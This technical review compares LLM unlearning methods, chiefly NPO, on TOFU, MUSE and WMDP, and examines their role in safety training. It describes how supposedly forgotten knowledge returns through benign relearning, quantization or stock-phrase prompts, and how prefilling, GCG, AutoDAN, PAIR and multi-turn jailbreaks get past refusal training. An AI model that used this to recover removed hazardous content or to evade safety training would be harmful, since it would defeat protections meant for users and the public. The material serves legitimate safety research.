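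In November 2026, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh reached nearly opposite verdicts in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*. They compared eleven methods, each at one fixed setting, on TOFU and MUSE, using Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters for TOFU. On TOFU's 10 percent task, they judged that NPO forgot well and didn't leak which data had been removed, but failed to preserve the knowledge it was meant to keep. SimNPO also failed on retention, and it only partly passed on forgetting and leakage.

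The two papers use similar names for measures that test different things. For retention, Tiwary and colleagues check whether replies about retained authors contain specific details such as names, so a fluent reply with the wrong name scores badly. In their leakage test, an attacker sees only the model's replies and tries to distinguish those about forgotten data from those about other data. NPO's damage to retained knowledge may have helped it pass, because the two sets of replies differ less when a model has become unreliable on everything. Dorna and colleagues use attacks that examine the probabilities of the forgotten answers, where overshooting is easier to see.

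Tiwary and colleagues also ask whether a company could show a user that it had acted on a removal request. Their *auditability* score measures how cleanly the drop in log-probability per token from the original model to the unlearned one separates the removed data from the retained data. NPO passed, which is unsurprising because it trains directly on the log-ratio, and this drop is the negative of the log-ratio divided by length. No method passed all four of their tests.

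### Tuning and luck

RMU's results differ sharply between papers. It ranked second in the comparison by Dorna and colleagues, with a utility of 0.61, after they searched over which layer it acts on and how strongly it pushes the model's activations. But in *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), which used Llama 3.1 8B, RMU had a utility of 0.000 with all five seeds on both the 5 percent and 10 percent tasks. The settings may explain part of the gap, though the two papers also used models of different sizes.

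The amount of tuning varies widely between papers. Dorna and colleagues allowed 27 trials per method, while Tiwary and colleagues allowed one. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) describes seven tuning runs on TOFU and six each on MUSE and WMDP. It also tunes the random seed, trying four values.

The choice of seed can affect forget quality more than the choice of method. *Temper-Then-Tilt* reports forget quality for each seed. On the 5 percent task, NPO ranged from 0.63 to 0.97 and averaged 0.79, while SimNPO ranged from 0.39 to 0.99 and averaged 0.75. SimNPO therefore had no advantage here, although Fan, Liu and colleagues had reported 0.99 for SimNPO and 0.79 for NPO. On the 10 percent task, NPO ranged from 0.065, which barely passes, to 0.367, with a utility of about 0.49.

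Gradient ascent with a retain loss scored 0.322 on the 10 percent task with one seed and at most 0.002 with the other four. The best score and the mean of 0.065 are both above the passing threshold, so reporting either one alone would hide the four failed runs. Utility was 0.000 in all five runs.

### Is a p-value a good measure of forgetting?

Forget quality is a p-value, so it exaggerates small differences in how closely a model matches the retrained one. On the 10 percent task, NPO's worst seed scored 0.065 and its best scored 0.367. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions was 0.0925 for the worst seed and 0.065 for the best. Those gaps differ by the equivalent of 11 questions out of 400, yet the best seed's p-value is more than five times the worst seed's.

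Scores on different tasks are also hard to compare, because the test is stricter with more questions. In results from Qin and colleagues, NPO with a retain loss scored 0.74 on ten authors and 0.45 on 20. Both scores correspond to gaps of 0.06 to 0.07, so it matched the retrained model about equally closely in the two tasks.

Forget quality can also depend on how the test answers are worded. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compares the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models give to the original answers and then to paraphrases, and forget quality changed considerably between the two. This is a serious problem for NPO and similar losses because they lower the probability of one particular wording, so a model can match the retrained model on one version of an answer but differ greatly from it on another.

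*CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark that extends TOFU's invented authors to images, reports that the p-value sometimes fails to reflect real differences in the data. The p-value did not rise or fall steadily in the paper's checks, while two common measures of distance between distributions did. *CLEAR* therefore replaces the p-value with one of those measures, the Jensen-Shannon distance.

A model can also pass the test while being useless. In *Temper-Then-Tilt*, RMU had an average forget quality of 0.53 on the 5 percent task but a utility of zero. The test uses only the relative probabilities of true and false answers about forgotten authors, and a broken model can have the right distribution by chance. Forget quality therefore means little without utility, which TOFU reports alongside it.

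Maini and colleagues chose the test because they wanted an unlearned model to be indistinguishable from a retrained one. A score based on wording can't establish this, since two very different replies may share equally few words with the correct answer. Comparing many unlearned models with many retrained ones, as a 2023 unlearning competition proposed, would be more thorough but takes far more computation than their test, which needs only one retrained model.

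The truth ratio has also done well in tests of how reliably it detects knowledge. Dorna and colleagues trained 60 models, half of them on facts about the 20 authors to be forgotten, in formats ranging from paraphrased answers to long biographies, and checked how well twelve measures separated the two halves. A slightly modified truth ratio did best. It gave a randomly chosen model with the knowledge a higher score than one without it 95 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for overlap in wording. When they also considered how the measures behaved after the models were compressed or trained further, extraction strength (how easily a model completes an answer from its opening) came first and the truth ratio third.

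It is probably better to keep the truth ratios and replace the p-value with either a distance or the gap itself. Dropping the retrained model as a reference creates a different problem. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) uses the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility as its main score on TOFU. On a score of the same kind, gradient ascent ranked first and most methods beat the retrained model. Such a score suits dangerous content better than personal data, where forgetting more than the retrained model does can reveal what the company removed.

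### News, books and hazardous knowledge

TOFU's forget set consists of short answers about people who don't exist. MUSE, with its BBC news articles and Harry Potter books, is closer to a copyright dispute. Besides the questions about forgotten and retained text and the privacy score, it tests whether the model can still recite the forgotten text. Qin and colleagues give these results for the news articles:

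| Model | Questions about forgotten text | Questions about retained text | Recitation of forgotten text | Privacy (0 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.9 | 54.3 | 58.3 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | 33.1 | 53.8 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| NPO, retain loss | 54.6 | 40.5 | 1.2 | 105.8 |
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 31.3 | 28.2 | 4.9 | 108.1 |

NPO without a retain loss destroyed the model's ability to answer anything. With a retain loss, the model recited much less of the articles it was meant to forget than a model that had never seen them, but it still answered most of the questions about them. The loss lowers the probability of the articles' exact sentences, but the model can still state the same facts in other words when asked. The privacy score swung from one extreme to the opposite one because the probability of the exact text went from suspiciously high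 to suspiciously low.

This result is much weaker than NPO's on TOFU. It might satisfy a publisher who objects to copying, because the model no longer copies, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who wants the facts removed. Gradient ascent with a retain loss came closer to the retrained model on the forgotten facts, but lost nearly half of the retained ones.

WMDP tests for hazardous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber security, and includes texts for use in unlearning. The knowledge comes from the model's original training data, so there is no retrained model for comparison. Unlearning succeeds if the model scores close to chance and keeps its general ability. Results for NPO conflict. Fan, Liu and colleagues found that it cut biosecurity accuracy to about chance but also greatly reduced general ability. Yang, Zhong and colleagues, who trained only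 selected layers, found that it barely changed biosecurity accuracy.

Independent comparisons don't settle how well these losses remove chosen knowledge. The *OpenUnlearning* software supports MUSE and WMDP, but Dorna and colleagues ranked the methods only on TOFU. They also acknowledge criticism that all three benchmarks are weak measures of progress.

### Models that see images

A model that handles both images and text may forget an answer when a question comes with a picture but still give it when the same question comes without one, or the reverse. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented personal profiles that included portraits. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B were made to forget 5, 10 or 15 percent of the profiles.

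NPO was one of the more balanced baselines, but it removed more knowledge on questions with a picture than on text-only questions. Gradient ascent showed the same imbalance. The NPO result is limited because Liu and colleagues used a model trained only on the retain set as NPO's reference model. A memorised answer then starts with a high log-ratio, and its gradient weight falls to 1 only when the answer is as unlikely as it would be for a model that had never seen the profile. That is a sensible point to start easing off, but anyone who had such a model could use it instead of unlearning.

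### Models that reason in writing

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer. A model trained to leave a fact out of its answer may still include it in the steps, so unlearning has to change both. In *CiPO*, Li, Chen and Ding (2026) tested several methods on R-TOFU, a version of TOFU that includes reasoning steps for every question. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

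On the 10 percent task, NPO raised the forgetting score for final answers from 0.14 to 0.29 and the score for the reasoning from 0.05 to 0.31, where 1 is complete forgetting. Accuracy fell from 62 percent to 0 on the GSM8K math problems and from 52 percent to 24 percent on MMLU, which is no better than guessing.

NPO may not have caused this collapse, because the baselines may have started from the wrong model. The public R-TOFU model had already collapsed before any unlearning, scoring 0 percent on GSM8K and 24 percent on MMLU. Li and colleagues noticed this and trained a working replacement, which they say they used in all their experiments. Yet the NPO results closely match the public model's. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was 612 on ordinary text after NPO, 603 for the public model and 52 for the replacement. Three methods that only teach some form of "I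 don't know" gave results similar to NPO's.

A second experiment avoided this problem by using DeepSeek's model without first training it on invented facts. Li and colleagues collected 260 questions about real public figures that the model could answer, then trained it to forget the answers to half of them.

| Method | Accuracy on forgotten questions | Leakage in the reasoning | Accuracy on retained questions |
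|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.0 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| NPO | 37.2 | No reasoning left | 23.0 |
| "I don't know" in the final answer only | 5.4 | 63.5 | 10.4 |
| CiPO | 31.8 | 44.5 | 81.5 |

NPO again seriously damaged the model, which stopped writing out its reasoning and lost more accuracy on the retained questions than on the forgotten ones. A second reasoning model, based on Qwen3 8B, also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 82 to 40 percent on the forgotten questions and from 78 to 47 percent on the retained ones. Training only the final answer to be "I don't know" kept almost all of the content out of the answers, but the reasoning steps before them still revealed most of it.

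CiPO trains the model to replace the forgotten fact with a false one. The model writes a false answer to each question, then reasoning that leads to it. After some ordinary training on these replies, each round of preference training uses them as the preferred answers and the model's current replies as the dispreferred ones. This preserved accuracy on the retained questions, but the model's reasoning still leaked the forgotten facts more than half as much as before. CiPO is not a negative-only method, because much of its training consists of imitating preferred answers, even though the model writes them itself.

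## Is the unwanted content erased or only made unlikely?

After training with NPO and a retain loss, a model almost stopped reciting the MUSE news articles but still answered most of the questions about them. A negative-only loss allows this outcome because it only lowers the probability of the labelled answers. Probabilities sum to 1, so other answers must gain what those lose, and the loss doesn't determine which ones.

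### Where the lost probability goes

Suppose a model chooses among four replies to a question about an author's birthplace, and training lowers only the first reply's logit, by 4.6, which divides its exponential by 100. The softmax then multiplies the other three probabilities by the same factor, about 2.5, so the probability the first reply loses is spread among them in proportion to their original probabilities.

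| Reply | Start | First logit lowered by 4.6 | One more gradient ascent step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She was born in Lisbon" (dispreferred) | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| "Her birthplace is Lisbon" | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| "She was born in Porto" | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| "I don't know" | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

In the third column, the probability of the dispreferred answer is close to zero, but the probability that the model names Lisbon has fallen only from 0.90 to 0.75.

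A real gradient ascent step changes all four logits. It lowers the dispreferred answer's logit by $\eta(1-p)$ and raises each other answer's logit by $\eta$ times that answer's probability, so the most likely alternative gets the largest boost. The last column shows one such step with $\eta=1$. The dispreferred answer's probability falls by only about 0.01, but the probability of its paraphrase rises by 0.10 because the two weaker alternatives also lose probability.

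Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the *squeezing effect* in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. In a softmax model, a negative gradient step on one answer always lowers that answer's probability and raises the probability of the most likely other answer. Among the remaining answers, likely ones tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. The effect tends to be stronger when a few answers already dominate or the dispreferred answer is already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) lists machine unlearning as one setting with such negative gradients, and *SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning, where it makes a model's answers less varied.

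NPO's gradient weight shrinks the steps where the squeezing effect is strongest. In the example, the dispreferred answer has fallen to about a fortieth of its original probability before the last step. At $\beta=1$, NPO would multiply that step by 0.05, and the paraphrase's probability would rise only from 0.74 to 0.745. At the more usual $\beta=0.1$, the weight would still be 0.82, and the paraphrase's probability would also reach 0.82.

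The example treats the four logits as independent, but in a language model all replies share the same parameters. Ren and Sutherland write the change in log-probabilities after one small step as

$$\Delta\log\pi\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}\,\mathcal{K}\,\mathcal{G}$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly an update on one text affects another, and $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for the softmax. If $\mathcal{K}$ is large between two wordings of a fact, suppressing one also suppresses the other. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether paraphrases gain or lose probability.

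### What the model says instead

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* gives an example from TOFU's 10 percent task with Llama 3.2 1B in which NPO made an answer unlikely without erasing the fact it contained. The original model replied that the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, it still replied, "She mainly writes in English," even though the probability score for the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and the overlap in wording from 1.00 to 0.20.

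To find out whether this was typical, the researchers collected varied replies from the original model and grouped them by likelihood. Another language model rated how close each reply was in meaning to the answer that training should remove. The likeliest fifth of the replies came closest, and replies from the NPO-trained model scored only slightly lower than that group and considerably higher than a retrained model's. Gradient ascent and NPO both made the likeliest replies more probable at first. These replies stayed likely under NPO, but under gradient ascent they too became improbable as the model collapsed.

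The paper's remedy is to penalise the likely alternatives as well. One version, BS-S, samples confident replies from the model and adds them to the forget set. The other, BS-T, spreads the penalty at each position over the $k$ likeliest tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BS-T}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_t\sum_v\big(\lambda q_t(v)+(1-\lambda)\mathbf{1}[v=y_t]\big)\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The distribution $q_t$ is the model's own, restricted to those $k$ tokens and rescaled to sum to 1. Training treats it as a constant. If the $k$ tokens have total probability $S$, one step changes the logit of an alternative token $v$ among them by $\eta\,\pi_\theta(v)(1-\lambda/S)$. When $\lambda$ is smaller than $S$, this logit still rises, but by less than under gradient ascent.

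Both versions got better ratings from the judge model than earlier methods did. Other measures showed little difference in forgetting. On TOFU's 10 percent task with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the forgetting score was 0.58 for BS-S and 0.57 for NPO. On WMDP, BS-S and NPO both reduced biosecurity accuracy to about chance, but MMLU accuracy fell from 58 percent before unlearning to 54 percent with BS-S and 44 percent with NPO.

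Ren and Sutherland's guarantees apply to a single step. In their study of negative learning, Wang and colleagues tested whether successive steps keep favouring the finished model's own replies, which they call *endpoints*. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ for the ordinary prediction loss on the endpoints, they score a training loss $\mathcal{L}$ at an earlier checkpoint $\theta_t$ by

$$\delta(\mathcal{L};\theta_t)=\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}(\theta_t)^\top\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

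A positive score means a small step on $\mathcal{L}$ would make the endpoints more likely. Because gradients add, the score also splits into contributions from the part of the loss that raises probabilities and the part that lowers them. In checks on two other training methods, the score followed the actual one-step change almost perfectly.

With $\beta=0.1$ and no retain loss, NPO's scores on TOFU stayed positive throughout training. The endpoints were answers to reworded forget-set questions. Wang and colleagues call this steady pull toward particular replies *target shaping*.

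The score can be negative even when the endpoints come from the same run. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, the full loss scored slightly below zero against its own endpoints. The part of the PPO loss that lowers probabilities pushed the model away from those endpoints throughout training. In DPO, the corresponding part pushed the model toward the endpoints only late in training, and only on prompts from a different dataset. Negative examples may therefore shape the model stably only when no positive term competes with them. The score doesn't measure whether the favoured replies still contain the forgotten fact, but the paraphrase results suggest that many do.

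### Recovery through harmless training

If a fact is still in the weights, later training may bring it back even when the new data don't contain it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, studied which data do this. In an earlier benchmark, text on a related topic had seemed most effective, but the datasets differed in size, so the models had taken different numbers of training steps. When Yoon and colleagues trained the models for equal numbers of steps and compared the best scores reached during training, most of the advantage disappeared for both gradient ascent and NPO. In the Harry Potter test, Latin filler text brought back about as much as passages about Harry.

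They then separated topic from sentence form on TOFU's 5 percent task, using Llama 2 7B. They tested whether the model could again give the full names of the forgotten authors after training on one of two sets. The first set contained other questions about those authors, such as where they were born. The second contained questions about the full names of different authors, so it matched the test questions in form but shared no facts with them. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the second set's average similarity to the test questions was 0.45, against 0.23 for the first.

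After unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO or an older method called SCRUB, training on same-form questions restored more names than training on questions about the forgotten authors. In one set of results, 23 steps on same-form questions restored 80 percent of the names, while 47 steps on questions about the forgotten authors restored none. A model retrained without data about those authors gave none of the names after either kind of training, so the restored names must have come from knowledge that unlearning had not removed.

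SCRUB suppressed the names fastest, but questions of the same form then restored them completely. Models trained to answer "I don't know", either directly or through DPO, also recovered almost fully within a few steps. Models trained with gradient ascent or NPO consistently recovered less. In tests by Fan, Liu and colleagues, SimNPO resisted relearning better than NPO.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the effect to stock wording. Many of the forgotten answers begin with phrases like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning suppressed those phrases more than the names themselves. When the researchers supplied the stock opening, an unlearned model still gave the correct name about 90 percent of the time. Training on questions of the same form restores the opening, and the model then gives the name. Including such questions in the retain set might reduce the problem by protecting the stock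 phrases, so that unlearning mainly suppresses the names.

One defence against relearning is to have GPT-4o rewrite the forget-set questions in varied forms before unlearning. With gradient ascent, the forgotten names did not return after 50 or more unlearning steps, even with later training on questions in the original form. Forgetting also took fewer steps, which limited the damage. The average score on retained authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 without the rewriting. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model worked nearly as well as GPT-4o for the rewriting. But the rewritten forget set no longer shared the original question form, so the result is weaker evidence about later training on data that resemble the rewritten questions.

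Other researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten content without any training, through rephrased, translated or adversarial prompts.

### Recovery at lower precision

Companies often store a model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. This is called *quantization*, and it can undo unlearning by accident. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that methods with a retain loss left on average 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent at 4 bits. With 8 bits, the results hardly changed. Their scores on the MUSE news articles were:

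| Model | Recitation, full precision | Recitation, 4-bit | Forgotten facts, full precision | Forgotten facts, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 18.5 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 16.2 | 0.0 | 25.4 |
| Gradient ascent, cross-entropy retain loss | 0.0 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 50.1 |
| NPO, cross-entropy retain loss | 0.3 | 33.2 | 46.1 | 51.4 |
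| Gradient ascent, KL retain loss | 14.1 | 33.8 | 27.1 | 50.9 |
| NPO, KL retain loss | 16.6 | 34.1 | 36.6 | 53.7 |

When both were quantized to 4 bits, the model trained using NPO with a retain loss was nearly indistinguishable from the original model. NPO without a retain loss had also destroyed the model's knowledge of the retained articles, and quantization partly restored that knowledge too, raising its score from 0.0 to 27.9. The forgetting and the damage evidently depended on the same small changes to the weights.

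The proposed explanation starts from the rounding rule. Quantization with $N$ bits replaces each weight $w$ by

$$\Delta\cdot\text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

The rounding step $\Delta$ is 1/8 of the largest weight at 4 bits and 1/128 at 8 bits. Unlearning with a low learning rate and a retain loss changes the weights only slightly, so most weights round to the same values as before. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same explanation for both gradient ascent and NPO, and proposes training low-rank adapters instead.

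But small changes should survive rounding better than this suggests. A tiny change can move a weight across a rounding boundary if the weight is already close to it, and across millions of evenly spread weights, the average change after rounding equals the average change before it. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, trace much of the recovery to the training software. Five of the seven public unlearning codebases they examined store weights in the 16-bit format bf16 when running on one GPU, and round to the nearest available value after every step. For weights between 0.0039 and 0.0078, those values are about 0.00003 apart. A typical step at the usual learning rate moves a weight by about 0.00001, less than half that gap, so rounding returns it to its previous value each time.

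With the MUSE code, 83 percent of the weights never changed. Nearly all the weights that did change were close to zero, where some 4-bit formats map a wide range of values to almost the same number. Yuan and Yuan then switched to *stochastic rounding*, which rounds up or down at random so that the average change is correct. For NPO with a retain loss on the MUSE news articles, the 4-bit model's recitation score fell from 30.2 to 0.09.

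Those models had forgotten too much, so Yuan and Yuan also compared runs stopped earlier. Quantization raised recitation by 24.9 points in the runs with ordinary rounding and by 2.1 points in those with stochastic rounding. The stochastic runs had also changed the weights more, which explains part of the difference. Recovery also depended on the 4-bit format. In a single-seed test with GPTQ, a common quantization method, recitation rose by about 10 points when each output channel had one scale and by about 2 points when each group of 128 weights had its own.

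On TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B, they measured the probability of the forgotten answers, in percent:

| Loss | Rounding in training | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | Nearest | 2.2 | 62.7 |
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | Stochastic | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | Nearest | 14.1 | 35.8 |
| NPO | Stochastic | 2.9 | 3.6 |

Rounding can also prevent forgetting during training. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, before any quantization, NPO left the score on answers meant to be forgotten at 49.7 percent with ordinary rounding and 5.7 percent with stochastic rounding. Some of the disagreement between published results for NPO may therefore come from how the software stored the weights. But stochastic rounding also makes each run more aggressive, so the learning rate or stopping point needs tuning again. On the same model, switching to stochastic rounding lowered the score on answers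 meant to be retained from 86 to 26 percent for gradient ascent with a retain loss.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried a different defence, SURE, which uses a learning rate 5 to 20 times higher but updates only the parts of the network with the largest forgetting gradients. On the Harry Potter books, adding SURE to NPO with a cross-entropy retain loss cut the recitation score at 4 bits from 66.0 to 0.0. The score on questions about the books fell only from 31.9 to 24.4, and retained knowledge dropped from 53.2 to 43.2. With the KL retain loss, SURE again reduced recitation, but the score on questions about the books rose slightly. *KUDA* (2026) reports that forgetting on MUSE and WMDP largely survived 8-bit and 4-bit storage, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits. Its method changes the model's internal representations instead of lowering answer probabilities.

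### Does the fading gradient make removal shallow?

NPO could plausibly make an answer unlikely without erasing the fact it contains, because it weights each answer as a whole. Suppose an answer contains 20 tokens of stock wording and a name, and training lowers each stock token's log-probability by 2 without affecting the name. The log-ratio is then −40, and at $\beta=0.1$ the weight is 0.04. NPO now trains very weakly on this answer, although the name is still as likely as before when it follows the stock wording. Gradient ascent would continue to train on the answer at full strength, and losses that weight each token separately would continue to lower the name's probability.

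Most of the evidence, however, points to weaknesses that NPO shares with other methods. Same-form questions also restored forgotten names after gradient ascent, which doesn't reduce the weight on an answer as it becomes less likely. With a retain loss, models trained by gradient ascent regained more of the news articles' facts at 4 bits than NPO models did, partly because they had lost more of them. Models trained by gradient ascent alone regained nothing, but the training had destroyed them, so this isn't evidence of deeper removal. Yuan and Yuan saw the same loss of training effects at 4 bits after ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, which uses no negative examples.

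NPO's fading gradient doesn't always make removal shallower. With one forget example, no retain loss and very small steps, NPO follows the same path as gradient ascent, only more slowly, so the same amount of forgetting would be equally easy to reverse. A difference can arise only from where training stops, or from how the gradient weights balance several forget examples against each other and against the retain loss.

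A direct test would vary $\beta$ alone, with gradient ascent as the limiting case. Each run would stop at the same average log-ratio on the forget set, with similar utility and the same rounding, and then go through the same harmless training and quantization. Comparison with a retrained model would show how much apparent recovery comes from the new data. If recovery increased with $\beta$, the fading weight would be a likely cause. If it stayed the same, the cause would be something the methods share, such as the narrow wording of the forget set or the small size of the weight changes. Existing comparisons don't hold these conditions fixed. In the Llama 3.1 8B runs with ordinary rounding, for example, gradient ascent had reduced the forgotten answers to 2.2 percent before quantization and NPO only to 14.1 percent, so more could be recovered after gradient ascent.

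## How well do these losses make a model safer?

Unlearning succeeds if a model gives plausible wrong answers about an author it should forget. Safety training is harder because the model must replace a harmful answer with a suitable reply, usually a brief refusal, and still answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. It is easier in one respect, because it does no harm to make a harmful answer far less likely than it would be in a model that was never trained on it.

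In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with an NPO term and a retain loss but no example refusals. Both models answered harmful questions with meaningless repetition, such as "useruseruser".

Experiments usually report the *attack success rate*, the percentage of harmful requests that get a harmful reply. Many of the requests are *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. A model that produces only gibberish has a rate near 0% if a judge reads its replies, but near 100% if the test counts every reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. The rates therefore mean little without checks of general ability and of *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

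### Refusals and NPO in one loss

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, combine NPO with refusal training. Many jailbreaks work by getting a model to begin a harmful reply, which it then tends to continue. For each harmful prompt $x$, they therefore append the first few tokens of a harmful answer $y_l$ and train the model to give a refusal $y_s$ from that point on. Their loss, dual-objective optimization for refusal (DOOR), is

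$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_s,y_l),\,k}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x,\,y_{l,<k})-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta R(y_l))\right]$$

where a random $k$ sets the length of the harmful opening. A retain loss on ordinary instructions has four times the weight of this loss. The training data contain 400 harmful prompts, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and 400 ordinary instructions.

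The case against DPO comes from comparing gradients. With the refusal as the preferred answer, DPO moves the parameters along

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta R(y_l)-\beta R(y_s)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

A single weight scales both halves of the step, so the push on the refusal fades once the gap is wide, even if only the harmful answer has moved. Suppose $\beta=0.5$, the value in these experiments, and training has lowered the harmful answer's log-ratio to −20 but left the refusal's at 0. The sigmoid has then dropped from 0.5 to 0.00005, and DPO has practically stopped raising the probability of refusing. The DOOR step, leaving out the harmful opening, is

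$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}}=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)-2\sigma(\beta R(y_l))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

Here the weight on the refusal is always 1. The gradient that makes the refusal more likely still shrinks as the refusal becomes nearly certain, as in ordinary next-token training, but it no longer depends on how likely the harmful answer is.

A second argument concerns unfamiliar attacks. If every reply $y$ has its own logit $s_y$, the DOOR step equals

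$$\nabla s_{y_s}-w\,\nabla s_{y_l}-(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla s_y],\qquad w=2\sigma(\beta R(y_l))$$

The last term lowers the logits of all replies in proportion to their probability, including harmful replies missing from the training data. In DPO this term cancels. Zhao, Cai and colleagues expect the term to help DOOR generalise, but their printed formula omits NPO's factor of 2, which makes the term's coefficient one half at the start of training. With the factor included, the coefficient starts at 0 and approaches 1 only as the harmful answer becomes unlikely. In refusal training alone, the coefficient is 1 from the first step. The term may explain an advantage over DPO, but it comes from the refusal training, and NPO weakens it.

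### What NPO adds to refusal training

The tests covered four kinds of attack. In *prefilling*, the attacker writes the opening of a harmful reply and lets the model continue. GCG and AutoDAN are automated searches for prompts that make a model comply. In multi-turn attacks, the attacker works up to the harmful request gradually over a conversation. HellaSwag measures general ability by testing whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a text. All figures are percentages.

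| Method | Llama 3 8B: prefilling | Llama 3 8B: GCG | Llama 3 8B: HellaSwag | Gemma 2 2B: prefilling | Gemma 2 2B: GCG | Gemma 2 2B: HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 30.7 | 57.7 | 34.6 | 19.0 | 53.6 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 56.4 | 6.0 | 14.8 | 47.8 |
| Refusal training | 7.1 | 14.3 | 56.4 | 1.0 | 15.6 | 51.3 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 56.5 | 0.9 | 10.6 | 50.4 |

Zhao, Cai and colleagues report results for NPO on its own only in plots. Against prefilling attacks, NPO performed more like DPO than like refusal training. Both NPO and DPO changed the model's behaviour mainly at the first few tokens of a reply, and a prefilling attack skips those tokens. Gradient ascent made the model produce gibberish.

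Refusal training accounts for most of the protection against prefilling. Adding NPO made little difference against prefilling attacks, but it cut GCG's success rate by about a third on both models. It also lowered AutoDAN's rate from 13.6 to 9.5 percent on Llama and from 2.0 to 1.5 percent on Gemma. In multi-turn attacks, DOOR did two points better than refusal training on Llama and two points worse on Gemma, a difference of about two conversations in each case.

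W-DOOR, a weighted version of DOOR, focuses refusal training on the tokens that matter most, such as "cannot". Each refusal token gets the weight $(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{1/\tau}$, where $\pi^*$ is its probability under a DPO-trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the reference model. At the paper's setting of $\tau=5$, a token that is 100 times as likely under the DPO-trained model gets a weight of 2.5. On Gemma, multi-turn attacks succeeded 34.7 percent of the time with W-DOOR and 52.5 percent with DOOR.

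The GCG and AutoDAN prompts came from searches against the original models, so the results don't show how well the trained models would resist attacks adapted to them. A published Llama model trained with Circuit Breaker, which changes the internal representations of harmful text, did better than DOOR on GCG, AutoDAN and multi-turn attacks, though its training data resembled the GCG and AutoDAN test set. But 33.8 percent of prefilling attacks succeeded against it.

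Over-refusal is harder to judge because the reported rates probably include refusals of unsafe questions. They come from XSTest, which has 250 safe questions that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The rates were between 40 and 46 percent for all the methods in the table, and about 41 percent for the original models. Every reported rate corresponds to a whole number of refusals out of 450, which suggests that the unsafe questions were counted. If so, a model that refused all the unsafe questions and none of the safe ones would score 44 percent.

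### Suppression that spreads

Safe Unlearning, the method in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, has the same three parts as DOOR but adds no harmful openings to the prompts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained models on 100 harmful questions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and 1,000 ordinary conversations, with no jailbreaks. They then attacked the models with 100 different harmful questions, using GCG and PAIR. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the request. They measured over-refusal as the percentage of XSTest's 250 safe questions that the model refused.

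| Training | Mistral: GCG | Mistral: PAIR | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama 3.1: GCG | Llama 3.1: PAIR | Llama 3.1: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 87 | 73 | 2.8 | 73 | 80 | 4.0 |
| Refusals | 84 | 65 | 5.6 | 68 | 69 | 4.4 |
| DPO, large $\beta$ | 28 | 41 | 17.6 | 34 | 48 | 8.8 |
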